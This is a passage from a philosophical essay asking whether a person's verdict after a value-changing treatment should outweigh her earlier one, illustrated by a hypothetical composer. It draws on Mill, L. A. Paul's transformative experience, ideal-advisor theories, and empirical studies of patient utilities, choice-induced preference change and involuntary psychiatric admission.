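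Even a judge with all her capacities has to compare something she has now with something she remembers. Crisp notes that when someone is choosing between two pleasures for this evening, nobody has experienced either one yet, so judges must rely on earlier pleasures of the same kind. Mill could accept this, since every comparison between different times relies on memory. A person who enjoys both philosophy and gin can also refresh the memory by having each again this week. The treated Ana can play a recording of her own quartet, but she can't recover what it was like to care about it. She could read about it in her old diaries, but by trusting them she would be deferring to her earlier verdict. Researchers can investigate how far such memories drift by studying people who have been in both states.

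Someone who remembers both ways of living perfectly might still have a preference distorted by how she acquired it. Mill described people like this. He adopted his father James Mill's theory that people come to enjoy a thing by repeatedly associating it with other pleasures. Millgram explains how this theory accounts for misers. A miser associates five dollars with each thing he could buy with it, such as a cappuccino or a used paperback. The pleasure of all these things attaches to the money, until he would rather have the money than any of them. He knows what both saving and spending are like, but he forgets that five dollars will buy only one of the things he has in mind.

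Everyone's preferences have a history like this, so that alone is not enough to dismiss a judge. Mill loved Pope's translation of the *Iliad* as a boy and read it twenty or thirty times, and Millgram suggests that he had little else to entertain him. A history discredits a preference only if it fails to connect the preference to real features of the thing. People value justice because so many other goods depend on it, much as the miser values money, but enjoying one of those goods doesn't use justice up, so it is no mistake to value justice above each of them.

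Ana is a harder case because, unlike the miser, she wouldn't be confused about any fact. One could ask instead how much her approval depends on the life she actually leads. If the treatment would have left her just as pleased with gardening, filing or watching television, her 9 is little evidence of what is good in her particular life.

The clinic's patients may also be unlike Ana. Suppose it offers the treatment to 1,000 composers, and 95 of the 100 who accept are delighted. Perhaps those who accepted were already tired of music. Their delight would then be weak evidence of how the 900 who refused would feel, and Ana may have more in common with the 900. Patients with regrets may also have stopped answering the clinic's letters. A careful clinic could correct these sampling faults by following every patient and choosing at random which volunteers to treat, but the treated patients would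 still have lost their interest in music. Mill's requirement that judges be used to observing themselves could make the panel less typical, because people who like examining their experience may be especially fond of the reflective pleasures he ranked highest.

When the judges disagree, majority rule works best if there is a single right answer. Gibbs thinks that Mill, like Plato, believed that one way of living is the most pleasant, and that one can identify it without consulting everyone's likes and dislikes. But if different lives suit different people, a 60–40 split may not mean that the minority is wrong. Crisp remarks that it would be absurd to ask a panel to choose between the pleasures of reading Tolstoy and of reading Dostoyevsky. For Ana, a few judges who loved music as much as she does would be better guides than a large majority who never cared for it.

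Mill faces a harder case when a rival panel of experienced people prefers what he calls the lower pleasure. A hundred former composers might vote for contentment and a hundred working composers for music. The working composers would say that the former composers have lost the capacity for music, and the former composers would say that the working composers have never known real peace. Mill can often break such a tie by pointing out that the philosopher also eats and sleeps, whereas the fool does no philosophy. Crisp adds that judges must enjoy a thing properly. Someone who likes reading Hegel only because it brings back memories of a beautiful lecturer is not a judge of philosophy. These replies exclude people who have only dabbled in the higher pleasure, but they don't exclude the former composers, who did more than that.

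Millgram argues that in a society where justice and liberty always came with electric shocks, people who had experienced justice and liberty would presumably not rank them very high. Mill wants to ignore such a society, but he also wants to use the judges' rankings to decide what kind of society to build. The clinic creates a similar problem on a small scale, since it produces the judges who then approve of it. Composers' verdicts are also shaped by their training, so counting the two panels' votes will not settle much.

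### When a later verdict deserves extra weight

These objections suggest four conditions for giving a later judgment more weight than an earlier one. The person judging should still be able to enjoy both ways of living. She should have lived both ways and, ideally, be able to return to either. Whatever changed her life should not also have produced her approval of the change. And people who made the opposite change should agree with her.

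| Condition | Ana today | Ana after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Both capacities intact | She loves music, and nobody has tested her capacity for lasting contentment | No, because music bores her |
| Access to both states | No, she knows only ordinary contentment | She has been in both, but cannot go back to caring about music |
| Independence from the cause of the change | Yes, because the clinic has not yet altered her values | No, the treatment produced her approval |
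| Agreement from people who moved the other way | Probably, if leaving treatment restores their old values | Probably not, for the same reason |

The last condition needs people who have come off the treatment. Suppose the clinic can reverse it, and asks 100 composers who have just started and 100 patients who have just stopped. If 95 of those who started prefer the treated life and 90 of those who stopped prefer the untreated one, most people in each group prefer the state they are now in, so their answers give Ana little help in choosing. If 95 of those who started and 80 of those who stopped prefer the treated life, she should take that more seriously, because the 80 prefer a state they are no longer in. Ana's own scores suggest the first result, since a patient whose old values returned would presumably rate the two lives as she does today, 6 for the untreated year and 2 for the treated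 one.

Mill's crisis is an example of agreement in both directions, because he thought his dejection was terrible both during it and after he recovered. Such agreement isn't enough without independence, however. An addict who has just stopped taking a drug may beg to go back to it, and so agree with those who have just started, but withdrawal could explain this even if the addict's life on the drug wasn't any good.

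A different treatment could give Ana a later verdict worth trusting. It might relieve her worry without affecting her love of music, and wear off when she stopped taking it. After a year on it and a year off, she might still love quartets but want to write fewer of them and spend more evenings with her husband. If other composers reached the same view both on the treatment and off it, she would have good reason to prefer that verdict to her present one.

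## What do people say before, during and after a change?

Ana cannot reverse the clinic's treatment to compare the two lives, but some surgical patients can. A colostomy leads the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Some colostomies are permanent, while others are surgically reversed. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 patients by post and 567 members of the public online. Of the patients, 100 had regained normal bowel function after a reversal. These former patients come closest to Mill's judges, since they had lived both with a colostomy and without one.

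Everyone valued life with a colostomy using the time trade-off, in which respondents say how many years in full health would be as good as, for example, ten years with the condition. Someone who answers eight gives the condition a utility of 0.8, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health.

Current colostomy patients gave life with a stoma much higher utilities than former patients did, and the former patients' answers resembled those of the public. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, which collects such figures for colorectal cancer, puts the gap between current and former stoma patients at 0.20. This means a former patient would give up about two more years out of ten than a current patient would to avoid living with a stoma. Having a colostomy seems to raise people's opinion of it only while they have one.

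Smith and colleagues suspect faulty memory: former patients may have applied a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them instead of recalling what their days had been like. Alternatively, the current patients' answers may have shifted because they had adapted, either by building a good life around the bag or by caring less about what it stopped them doing. They may also have been rationalising, thinking well of their situation because it was uncomfortable to think badly of it. The former patients had a reason to rationalise too, since they had gone through another operation to be rid of the colostomy. And people who expected a reversal may never have needed to adapt. Smith and colleagues compared different people in different states, so their design cannot separate these explanations.

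Researchers can check people's memories by interviewing them more than once. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* describes three interviews with 44 patients with spinal cord injuries. At the first interview, the patients expected their health rating to rise by 0.16 by the third, but it rose by only 0.06. Between the second and third interviews their ratings fell by 0.02, yet they recalled a rise of 0.06. With so few patients, chance could explain both the fall and the recalled rise. Even repeated interviews can't show whether a patient means the same thing by a rating each time. Someone who has got used to a wheelchair may give a 7 to a day she would once have rated a 5, because her idea of a good day has changed.

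### What healthy people get wrong

Patients often rate a condition more highly than people without it do. *Decision-making strategies* quotes early figures for kidney dialysis and colostomies. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* reports a time trade-off survey of about 200 patients with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, and 221 members of the public. Both groups rated descriptions of mild and severe disease, with and without fistulas, which are abnormal channels from the bowel to the skin.

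| Condition | Patients | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Colostomy | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Severe Crohn's disease with fistulas | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Severe Crohn's disease | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Mild Crohn's disease with fistulas | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mild Crohn's disease | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Patients and other people rate mild Crohn's disease about the same, and for pain the usual gap between them is reversed. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that pain patients gave pain lower utilities than other people did. They had expected this because pain has no clear outward sign, so people who don't have it can easily underestimate it. If patients simply rated whatever condition they had more favorably, pain patients would have given pain higher utilities. Their low ratings look more like the result of learning something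 about pain that healthy people miss.

Healthy people also seem to overlook how well they would cope. *Decision-making strategies* describes work by Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein, who asked people to think about how they might adapt to a chronic illness or disability. The disagreement between healthy and sick people then shrank. So part of it comes from a mistake that people can correct before they become ill or disabled.

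Kahneman (2008) gave another reason to doubt the public's answers, which most countries use to value health states. He argued that when sighted people say how much life they would trade to avoid blindness, researchers are measuring fear. Someone imagining blindness may think mainly about losing their sight, while someone who has been blind for ten years is describing everyday life.

Patients' ratings are not necessarily more accurate than the public's. Patients may overstate how well they are doing, for instance to spare the people who look after them. *It must be awful for them* (2006) also warns that ratings depend on the task, because people who rate a single condition with nothing to compare it to tend to give a noncommittal answer. It suggests that patients, who know how much a disease can vary, should see a bigger difference between mild and severe cases than other people do. In the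 Crohn's figures, however, the gap between mild and severe disease was smaller for patients (0.14) than for the public (0.23).

### Does choosing something make people like it more?

The clinic's patients asked for the treatment, and choosing it might have made them approve of it. Psychologists have studied this since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. Participants rank a set of objects, choose between two of them, and then rank the set again. The chosen object usually moves up and the rejected one moves down. Psychologists took this as a sign of rationalisation, on the theory that people feel uncomfortable about the good points of whatever they turned down.

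Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the same movement would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose someone ranks fifteen art prints in a hurry, putting a Monet seventh and a Chagall ninth, and then picks the Chagall. The choice suggests they liked the Chagall more than their ranking implied. When they rank the prints again, the Chagall will probably rise, whether or not choosing it changed their preferences.

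Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen prints twice. Before the second ranking, half the students chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. The other half made that choice after the second ranking, and did not know about it while ranking. Between the two rankings, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 places in the second. The difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

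In a second experiment, Chen and Risen told 100 students that they would definitely receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart in the rankings by 1.94 places when the choice came before the second ranking and by 0.94 when it came after. Choosing might explain the difference of about one place, but that difference was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold.

Later researchers adopted controls like these. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies with such controls, covering 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that the result was inflated by failed studies going unpublished. In a comparison of two groups with an effect of that size, the preferences of a random person who had chosen would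 shift more than those of a random person who had not about 61% of the time.

Not every experiment has found that choices change preferences. In some studies, people choose between items they have rated equally, and those who reject an item once tend to reject it again. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* argues that this does not show a change in preferences. It also reports a new experiment that required participants to compare the items directly and found no change. One negative result is weak evidence against 43 studies, but the effect may depend on how researchers ask the question.

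Even if the effect is real, it could come from learning rather than rationalisation. People who have to choose between two prints look at them harder, and may notice something they missed when ranking fifteen at once. The corrected experiments separate the effect of choosing from preferences that people already had, but they don't separate learning from rationalisation. Either way, a shift of about one place in fifteen is small beside Ana's move from 2 to 9. If she chose the treatment herself, having chosen it might raise her later approval a little, but the treatment would cause most of the change.

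### Letting a coin decide

Researchers can't assign people to quit their jobs or leave their partners, and people who do these things differ in many ways from people who don't. Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, worked around this problem with a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year from January 2013. Levitt asked participants to follow the coin for at least two months, and surveyed them after two months and after six.

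In Levitt's coin-toss study, about 56% of respondents facing important decisions, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, had followed the result of the toss by the first survey. The figure would have been 50% if the toss had made no difference, so getting "change" rather than "no change" made people about 12 percentage points more likely to make the change. After six months, people who had got "change" on an important decision were happier on average, and more satisfied with their decisions, than those who had got "no change". Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about major changes.

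This is better evidence than testimonials, because chance decided who got which recommendation. It supports the claim that making the change caused the extra happiness, but it can't show how. Some participants may have learned that the new life was less frightening than they had expected. Others may have adapted quickly to a new job, or felt a need to justify a drastic step, although people who stayed also had a decision to justify. Faulty memory is less of a concern, because Levitt asked people how happy they were at the time of the survey. Attachment to the status quo probably affected what participants did at first, since after two months they had made fewer changes than they had predicted. By six months, the shortfall had disappeared.

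Levitt warns that his participants were far from typical. Many heard of the site through the Freakonomics podcast and blog, and some may have lied about following the coin. He received 13,935 completed surveys at two months but only 8,159 at six. If people whose changes had gone badly were less willing to answer, the results would make change look better than it was. The study also covers only people who, unlike Ana, were close to undecided.

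### Leaving a simulated life

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Many readers would refuse to plug in, and philosophers often conclude that people value contact with reality as well as pleasure. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking participants to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine, and to say whether they would leave.

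What he told them about their real lives varied, as The Chronicle of Higher Education reported:

| Real life outside the machine | Would leave |
|---|---|
| No information | 54% |
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard's explanation was that people value the life they are used to, even if it is virtual. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) suggests that risk aversion may also play a part. Risk aversion would make most sense as an explanation when participants know nothing about the life outside. It less obviously explains why half the participants would turn down the artist's life in Monaco.

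Some of those who refused to leave the machine may have wanted to stay with the friends and family they love there, even if they cared little about the status quo itself. De Brigard's participants were all students answering a hypothetical question. None had been through the change, so the experiment cannot show how learning, adaptation or failing memory would affect their verdicts afterward.

Attachment to the status quo is a reason to discount Ana's earlier verdict as well as her later one. Suppose it adds 2 points to whichever life she is leading when she answers. Removing it would then reduce the conflict between her verdicts but not end it. Before treatment, she would score an untreated year at 4 instead of 6, still above the treated year's 2. After treatment, she would score a treated year at 7 instead of 9, still above the untreated year's 3.

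### Patients admitted against their will

Laws on involuntary psychiatric admission are based on the premise that acute illness can stop people from recognising that they need hospital care. If so, patients should come to agree with their admission once the acute phase has passed. In the largest study of whether they do, researchers recruited involuntary patients in eleven European countries between 2003 and 2005. After one month and again after three, they asked each patient, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" Patients answered on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right).

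After one month, 55% of patients gave a score above the midpoint of 5, and after three months 63% did. At three months, 11% chose the midpoint, so not all of the other 37% thought the admission was wrong. About 27% chose a score below the midpoint, including 13% who chose 0.

These percentages leave out most of the patients the researchers had hoped to study. Of 4,651 eligible patients, 728 left before anyone could ask them to take part, 771 were too unwell, and 826 refused. The researchers interviewed the remaining 2,326 in the first week, and 1,497 of those answered the question at three months. So about 20% of all eligible patients are known to have approved, about 12% are known not to have, and the views of the other 68% are unknown. The approval rate among all eligible patients could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 88%. Neither extreme is likely, but the 63% covers only those who answered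 at three months. The rise from 55% may also be partly due to which patients dropped out between the two interviews.

Approval at three months ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one. Differences in diagnosis, initial symptoms and the patients' backgrounds did not explain the variation between countries. If patients came to approve only because they had recovered their judgement, similar patients should give similar answers wherever they were treated. How staff behaved towards them may also matter, but the researchers did not measure it. Views were among the most favourable in Germany and Slovakia, where the law protects patients relatively well, and unfavourable in England, where protections are weak. The researchers noted this pattern but called any link between legal protection and patients' views speculative.

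In a longer English follow-up, *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2009) identified 1,570 eligible patients in 22 hospitals, interviewed 778 in the first week, and reached 396 of them again after a year. Of those 396, 40% thought their admission had been justified and 60% were neutral or disagreed. Most of the others had refused, failed to respond, withdrawn their consent or moved without trace. Priebe and colleagues suspect that approval would have been lower if they had reached everyone.

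Patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to approve of their admission a year later. Each extra point on a ten-point satisfaction scale went with about 27% higher odds of approval. Some of the later approval may therefore have been there almost from the start. But satisfaction with treatment isn't the same as approval of the admission, and Priebe and colleagues did not ask about the admission in the same way in the first week, so it is unknown how many patients changed their minds.

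Other predictors are harder to interpret. In the European study, patients who lived with others approved more often, and the researchers suggested that talking things over at home might have helped. In the English study, patients who lived alone approved more often, and Priebe and colleagues suggested that these patients might have valued the company. Both explanations are plausible, but neither deserves much confidence because the findings conflict.

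Many patients had not recovered far, so recovery may explain only some of their approval. *Coerced Hospital Admission and Symptom Change* (Kallert, Katsakou and colleagues, 2011) found that symptoms improved only to a limited extent after coerced admission. *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes following involuntary hospital admission* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2011) found limited health and social gains over a year. Approval that did come from recovery would count as learning if patients came to see dangers they had missed.

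Patients might also approve because they had adapted to hospital life, wanted to make sense of what had happened, or misremembered the crisis. Some of the 14% of European patients still in hospital at three months may have wanted to please the staff. A score from 0 to 10 cannot separate these reasons. Researchers could learn more by asking patients why they had changed their minds and comparing their accounts with records made during the crisis. They would also need to follow similar patients whom doctors had decided not to admit, because some of them may have been just as glad to be left at home.

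## Can you choose rationally who to become?

Ana's clinic has fully and accurately described the treated life to her. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people facing some other big decisions can't get such a description, because only those who have had the experience know what it is like. If the experience may also change what a person cares about, Paul thinks the usual method of choosing rationally doesn't work.

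In Paul's best-known example, from *The Transformative Experience*, you have a single chance to become a vampire, with immortality, great strength and new senses. You would live on the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. When you ask for details, they say that no human could understand. In *Vampires and life decisions*, a post for Oxford University Press, the friends say things like "I'd never go back, even if I could." Like the clinic's patients, they are delighted with the thing that changed them.

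Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, compares a prospective parent to the philosopher Frank Jackson's fictional neuroscientist Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every scientific fact about colour vision, but she learns what seeing red is like only when she leaves and sees something red. Until then, she can't tell whether it will delight or terrify her. Paul thinks that people who have never held their own newborn are just as ignorant of what having a child will be like. They may feel elated or fall into postnatal depression, and for most of them the experience will also change what they care about most.

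### Paul's argument

Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey with the same title as Paul's book, and Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, both reconstruct the argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally, people list the possible outcomes of each option, give each outcome a value and a probability, multiply the two and add up the results. They then take the option with the highest total, which is its expected value.
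2. In a personal decision, much of an outcome's value is subjective, meaning that it depends on what living that outcome would be like for the person choosing.
3. People work out this subjective value by imagining themselves in the outcome, and to do that they need experience of something similar.
4. A human has experienced nothing similar to being a vampire, and a childless person has experienced nothing similar to having their own child.
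5. So they can't put a value on that outcome, and they can't do the calculation in step 1.
6. The experience may also replace their core preferences. Even if they knew what it would be like, they would still have to decide whether to value it by their old preferences or their new ones.
7. So when an experience is both unknowable in advance and value-changing, the rule in step 1 gives no answer.

Someone who doesn't know what an outcome is like can't give it a value. If their values will change, they may have two values for the same outcome, one by their present values and one by their later values, and the rule doesn't specify which to use. Tasting Vegemite for the first time, another of Paul's examples, usually causes only the first problem, since it rarely changes anyone's core values. Ana's treatment causes only the second, because she has all four of her scores but they conflict.

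Paul concludes that people who decide whether to have a child by imagining what parenthood would be like are not choosing rationally, whichever option they pick. They might guess its value correctly, but they would have no good grounds for the guess. Paul also considers rules for people who don't know the probabilities, such as maximin, which recommends the option with the least bad worst outcome. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use maximin to order the steak, because they know roughly how unpleasant bad seafood is. But someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can't apply the rule, because they don't know how bad the worst outcome would be.

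### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that people ask whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they would become, rather than whether it would be better than their present life. Paul thinks that this discovery has a value of its own, whether the experience turns out well or badly. People can know in advance whether they want to make it, so they can rationally choose whether to have a child on that basis.

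This proposal could also give you a reason to wirehead. Suppose a surgeon offers an electrode that would keep you blissful for life and end your interest in everything else. You don't know what that is like, and it would change who you are. If you are curious enough to find out, the proposal gives you the same kind of reason to accept the electrode as to have a child. Paul considers only experiences that reflect reality, which would rule out a simulated life, but a person can feel bliss from an electrode without believing anything false.

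Paul could reply that the proposal recommends the electrode only to people who want to find out what it is like, and that everyone else can rationally refuse. A defender could add that someone with an electrode would soon have little left to discover, while parents keep discovering things for decades. But this requires a way to compare discoveries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports the philosopher Agnes Callard's objection that Paul doesn't have one. Without one, Paul's proposal can't help anyone choose between two transformative experiences. If Paul did say which discoveries are more worthwhile, that standard would guide the choice, and curiosity would matter much less.

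Villiger reports another objection, that Paul has to say where the value of discovery comes from. If it comes from what the new experience is like, people can't know it in advance. If it comes from something else, such as having a wider range of experiences, it is one of the values that Paul says can't settle these decisions, because the unknown experience might be good or bad enough to outweigh them. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, also finds it odd to think of having a child as a way of learning what having a child is like. In any case, the proposal doesn't help Ana, who has nothing to discover because she knows exactly what the treatment would do.

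### Asking people who have done it

Many of Paul's critics think people can learn enough beforehand to make the usual calculation. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, draws partly on her own life. She had sometimes felt like a parent to a sister seven years younger and had watched a close friend raise a baby. When she had her own child, she felt a new kind of joy, but one she had expected. She accepts that nobody knows in advance whether their baby will sleep well or fall seriously ill. But that is ordinary uncertainty, and she thinks people can know a good deal about what each possibility would be like.

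According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that Harman may already have had the transformative experience before becoming a mother. This is possible, but it weakens Paul's conclusion about parenthood, because anyone who has helped bring up a younger sibling might then know enough to choose.

Harman also argues that people can know an experience is good without knowing what it is like. In Harman's example, many people have opened a mysterious box. They all say that it gave them an amazing experience unlike anything they had expected, they don't seem deluded, and their lives seem to have become more fulfilling. It would be rational to open the box. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa similarly argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that partial knowledge of a new experience is often enough to estimate how likely one is to find it desirable.

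Chang shows how such an estimate could work, using the case of Mike May, who regained some of his sight after 43 years of blindness. Suppose May thought before the operation that sight had a 50% chance of being thrilling, a 35% chance of being confusing and depressing, and a 10% chance of being frightening. He had felt all these things before, so he could roughly value each one. If he valued them at 9, 3 and 2, and gave the remaining 5% a neutral 5, the expected value of sight would be 4.5 + 1.05 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 6. He could then compare that with the value of staying blind. Chang adds that how sight feels is only part of what matters. May could also expect to depend less on other people and be closer to his family, and he could value those changes without knowing what seeing is like.

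In reply, Paul (2019) distinguishes between knowing that one will like something and knowing what it is like. A blind man who is told that green will be his favourite colour still doesn't know what seeing green is like. Paul also thinks that people who rely on such information without being able to imagine the outcome are not choosing authentically. Friedman doubts this, since someone who has always badly wanted a child seems to choose authentically by acting on that desire, however they came to have it. Friedman also points out that Paul accepts that people can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark, even though they don't know exactly what a mauling is like. They might conceivably enjoy it, but nobody takes that possibility seriously.

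There is also some evidence that imagination works as well for transformative experiences as for familiar ones. A meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which Villiger cites, found that people were no worse at predicting their feelings about transformative outcomes than about familiar ones.

Other people's reports are less useful if those people differ from the listener in ways that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example based on work by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one can't assume her own chance of finding birth miraculous is 50%. With a deeper change, she may not even know which differences are relevant.

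Parents may also be glad they had children only because they love them, so Harman advises asking them why they are glad. A mother's testimony is better evidence if she compares what she gained with what she gave up than if she only says she couldn't live without her son.

Even a careful answer of this kind from one of the clinic's patients wouldn't settle Ana's question, because she and the patient could agree about every gain and loss and still disagree about whether the exchange was worth it.

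### The old person and the new one

Edna Ullmann-Margalit described this difficulty in 2006, eight years before Paul's book appeared. She wrote about big decisions, which change the core of who a person is and are hard or impossible to reverse. Chang retells her story of a man who doesn't want to become the "boring type" who has children. He eventually has a child and becomes as boring as his friends who are parents, but he is happy and approves of what he has become.

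He predicted the change correctly, so ignorance wasn't his problem. In this report's terms, his change was self-endorsing. Ullmann-Margalit thought such a decision replaces a person's "rationality base", the beliefs and desires by which they judge what is rational to do. The old person has good reasons to stay childless, and the new person has good reasons to be a father. She concluded that, with no common standard for choosing between them, he can only make a leap of faith, which she called "opting".

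Pettigrew suggests treating future values as one more thing to be uncertain about. People can find out how parenthood changed what others cared about, and estimate how likely it is to change them in the same way. Today the man scores family life at 4 and childless life at 6. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance he will become a contented father who scores family life at 9, and a 20% chance he will become a resentful one who scores it at 3. His expected future score for family life is then 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8.

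Even if the 7.8 is an excellent forecast, he has no reason to act on it unless the father's scores should count for more than his own 4. More research would make the forecast more accurate, but it wouldn't settle whose scores he should use. Pettigrew recognises this and proposes a weighted average of a person's values at different times, but someone then has to choose the weights. Ana already knows her later scores, so she doesn't need a forecast.

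Chang thinks theories of rational choice can handle such cases. By default, people can choose by their present preferences, after considering how those preferences may change. If the man learns that he would probably be ecstatic as a father, he may decide now that the risk is worth taking. If he learns that he would be miserable but deluded about it, he may become more determined to stay childless. Villiger reports a similar objection to Paul, that standard decision theory uses only a person's current preferences, so future changes don't disrupt it.

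Under this rule, Ana should refuse, because she already knows about the 9 and still scores the treated year at 2. But Chang also describes another possible rule, under which future preferences would sometimes take priority, and doesn't argue that present preferences always must. Chang argues that theories of rational choice have ways to reach an answer, which doesn't show that their default answer is right.

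One argument for present values is that the new person is, for practical purposes, someone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Chan applies this argument to Pascal's Wager, which recommends trying to believe in God for the sake of eternal happiness. If faith would make an unbeliever a different person in this practical sense, the unbeliever would not benefit from the believer's happiness. By the same reasoning, Ana would not benefit from the treated woman's contentment. But this reasoning also implies that Ana would lose nothing if the treatment left that woman in constant pain, and Ana would surely dread such a treatment for her own sake.

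Ullmann-Margalit also gave some practical advice, which was to take big decisions in small steps and keep a way back. A couple can live together before they marry, for instance. Suppose the clinic splits Ana's treatment into ten doses, and each dose moves her scores a tenth of the way from her present values to her later ones:

| Doses taken | Untreated year | Treated year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
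| 2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 9 |

After four doses, she is indifferent between the two lives. After the fifth, she wants to finish the course. If she were unsure what the treatment felt like, she could learn something from the early doses and stop. But if she could decide again before each dose, she would gradually come to decide by different values. Before starting, she would have to decide whether a request she makes after the fifth dose to continue should count.

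### Commitment and aspiration

Chang's own account is about choices where the choosing itself changes the person, whatever happens afterward. One example is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her wealthy life to volunteer as a doctor in a war-torn region. Her choice may change who she is before she treats any patients there. Chang thinks people can create new reasons for themselves by committing to something. A parent has a reason to look after a child's needs because doing so is good for the child, and can have a further reason because they have committed themselves to the child.

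Chang lets the new reasons decide the matter only when the reasons a person already has don't settle it, so that people can't justify anything they like by committing to it. This can happen when two options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Two very different careers might be on a par if a small pay rise in one wouldn't settle which to choose.

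Commitment could help Bykvist's philosopher choose between Oxford and the fiddle, if those lives are on a par. It can't help Ana if her reasons come from her values, because her present values clearly favour one life and her later values clearly favour the other. She could commit to one only if the lives were on a par by some other standard, and she would need a reason to use that standard. The treatment would also change her whether or not she had committed to it.

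Callard thinks people can rationally grow into values that they only partly understand, a process she calls aspiration. Someone who wants to appreciate wine may at first taste little difference between wines. But they have a vague idea that there is something worth appreciating, which gives them a provisional, or "proleptic", reason to keep tasting and learning. Callard thinks becoming a parent is often less abrupt than Paul suggests, because many people spend a long time thinking and learning about it first.

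Callard's account deals with changing values better than the others, because the present and later values are connected from the start. The beginner already wants to appreciate wine, and the expert understands what the beginner was looking for. Pettigrew's Giang, who wants to loosen up, could aspire in the same way. But this connection is missing when people reject the values they would acquire. Ullmann-Margalit's man saw nothing good in becoming the boring type, so he wasn't aspiring to it.

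Ana might aspire to be calmer. She could take fewer commissions and learn to spend an evening without working, and as she came to appreciate the calm she could judge how much it was harming her music. The treatment would give her contentment without this learning, and would end the interest she wants to keep. She doesn't aspire to that, so Callard's account gives her no reason to accept the treatment.

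## Could an ideally informed version of the person decide?

Neither Ana today nor the treated Ana fully understands both lives, so some philosophers would consult an imaginary third Ana who does. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and without errors of reasoning. Railton's adviser is a better-informed version of the same person, whereas Mill relied on the experience of other people.

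*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote, explains why the adviser has to want things on the person's behalf. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, wants it only by mistake, so what they would want if they knew more seems a better guide. But a fully informed person would not want to look up film times, because they would already know them, while looking them up may still be a good idea for an ordinary filmgoer.

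*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) describes part of these theories' appeal. If Ana's good depends on her own motivations, even ones she would have only in imaginary circumstances, it is easier to see why she should take an interest in it. She can also be wrong about it, because she may not know what she would want if better informed.

If the proposal worked, it would settle Ana's case. Suppose the adviser understood forty years of each life and scored an untreated year at 7 and a treated year at 4. Ana should then refuse, and the treated Ana would be wrong about her own good, however contented she was. If the adviser instead scored an untreated year at 5 and a treated year at 8, Ana should accept, and her present judgment would be mistaken. The adviser's answer would be the same whether she asked before or after the treatment.

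But Ana already knows nearly all the facts and still prefers to refuse. The adviser would have to grasp the same facts more vividly than she does, and critics doubt that anyone could do this and still be a suitable judge of her life.

### How the adviser learns the facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt, who held a similar view, described a way of taking in the facts that he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, people draw on the science of their day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. They then repeatedly and vividly bring to mind every piece of this information that could affect their desires. Brandt held that whatever they would want at the end is rational for them to want. He called the process value-free because it uses only facts and logic.

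Velleman objects that the way someone presents a fact can change the response to it. The clinic might show Ana a film of a former composer laughing through dinner with her husband. A friend might show her a photograph, taken the same evening, of the woman's piano under a dust sheet. Both are accurate and vivid, but Ana may be drawn to the treatment after seeing the film and repelled by it after seeing the photograph. Brandt can't tell her to trust whichever one produces the right desire, because the procedure was supposed to determine which desire is right.

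Brandt's best reply is probably to use many presentations and look for a preference that Ana forms after nearly all of them. Suppose she could go through the facts in 100 different ways, with her memory of the previous attempt wiped each time. If she preferred composing after 95 of them, the presentation would hardly matter. If she preferred it after only 55, she might have no settled informed preference, and it would be more honest to say so than to pick a winner. This reply means giving up the claim that there is an answer in every case. Someone would also have to choose the 100 presentations, and if the clinic chose them, it could bias the result by including many films about dinner.

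### Living both lives

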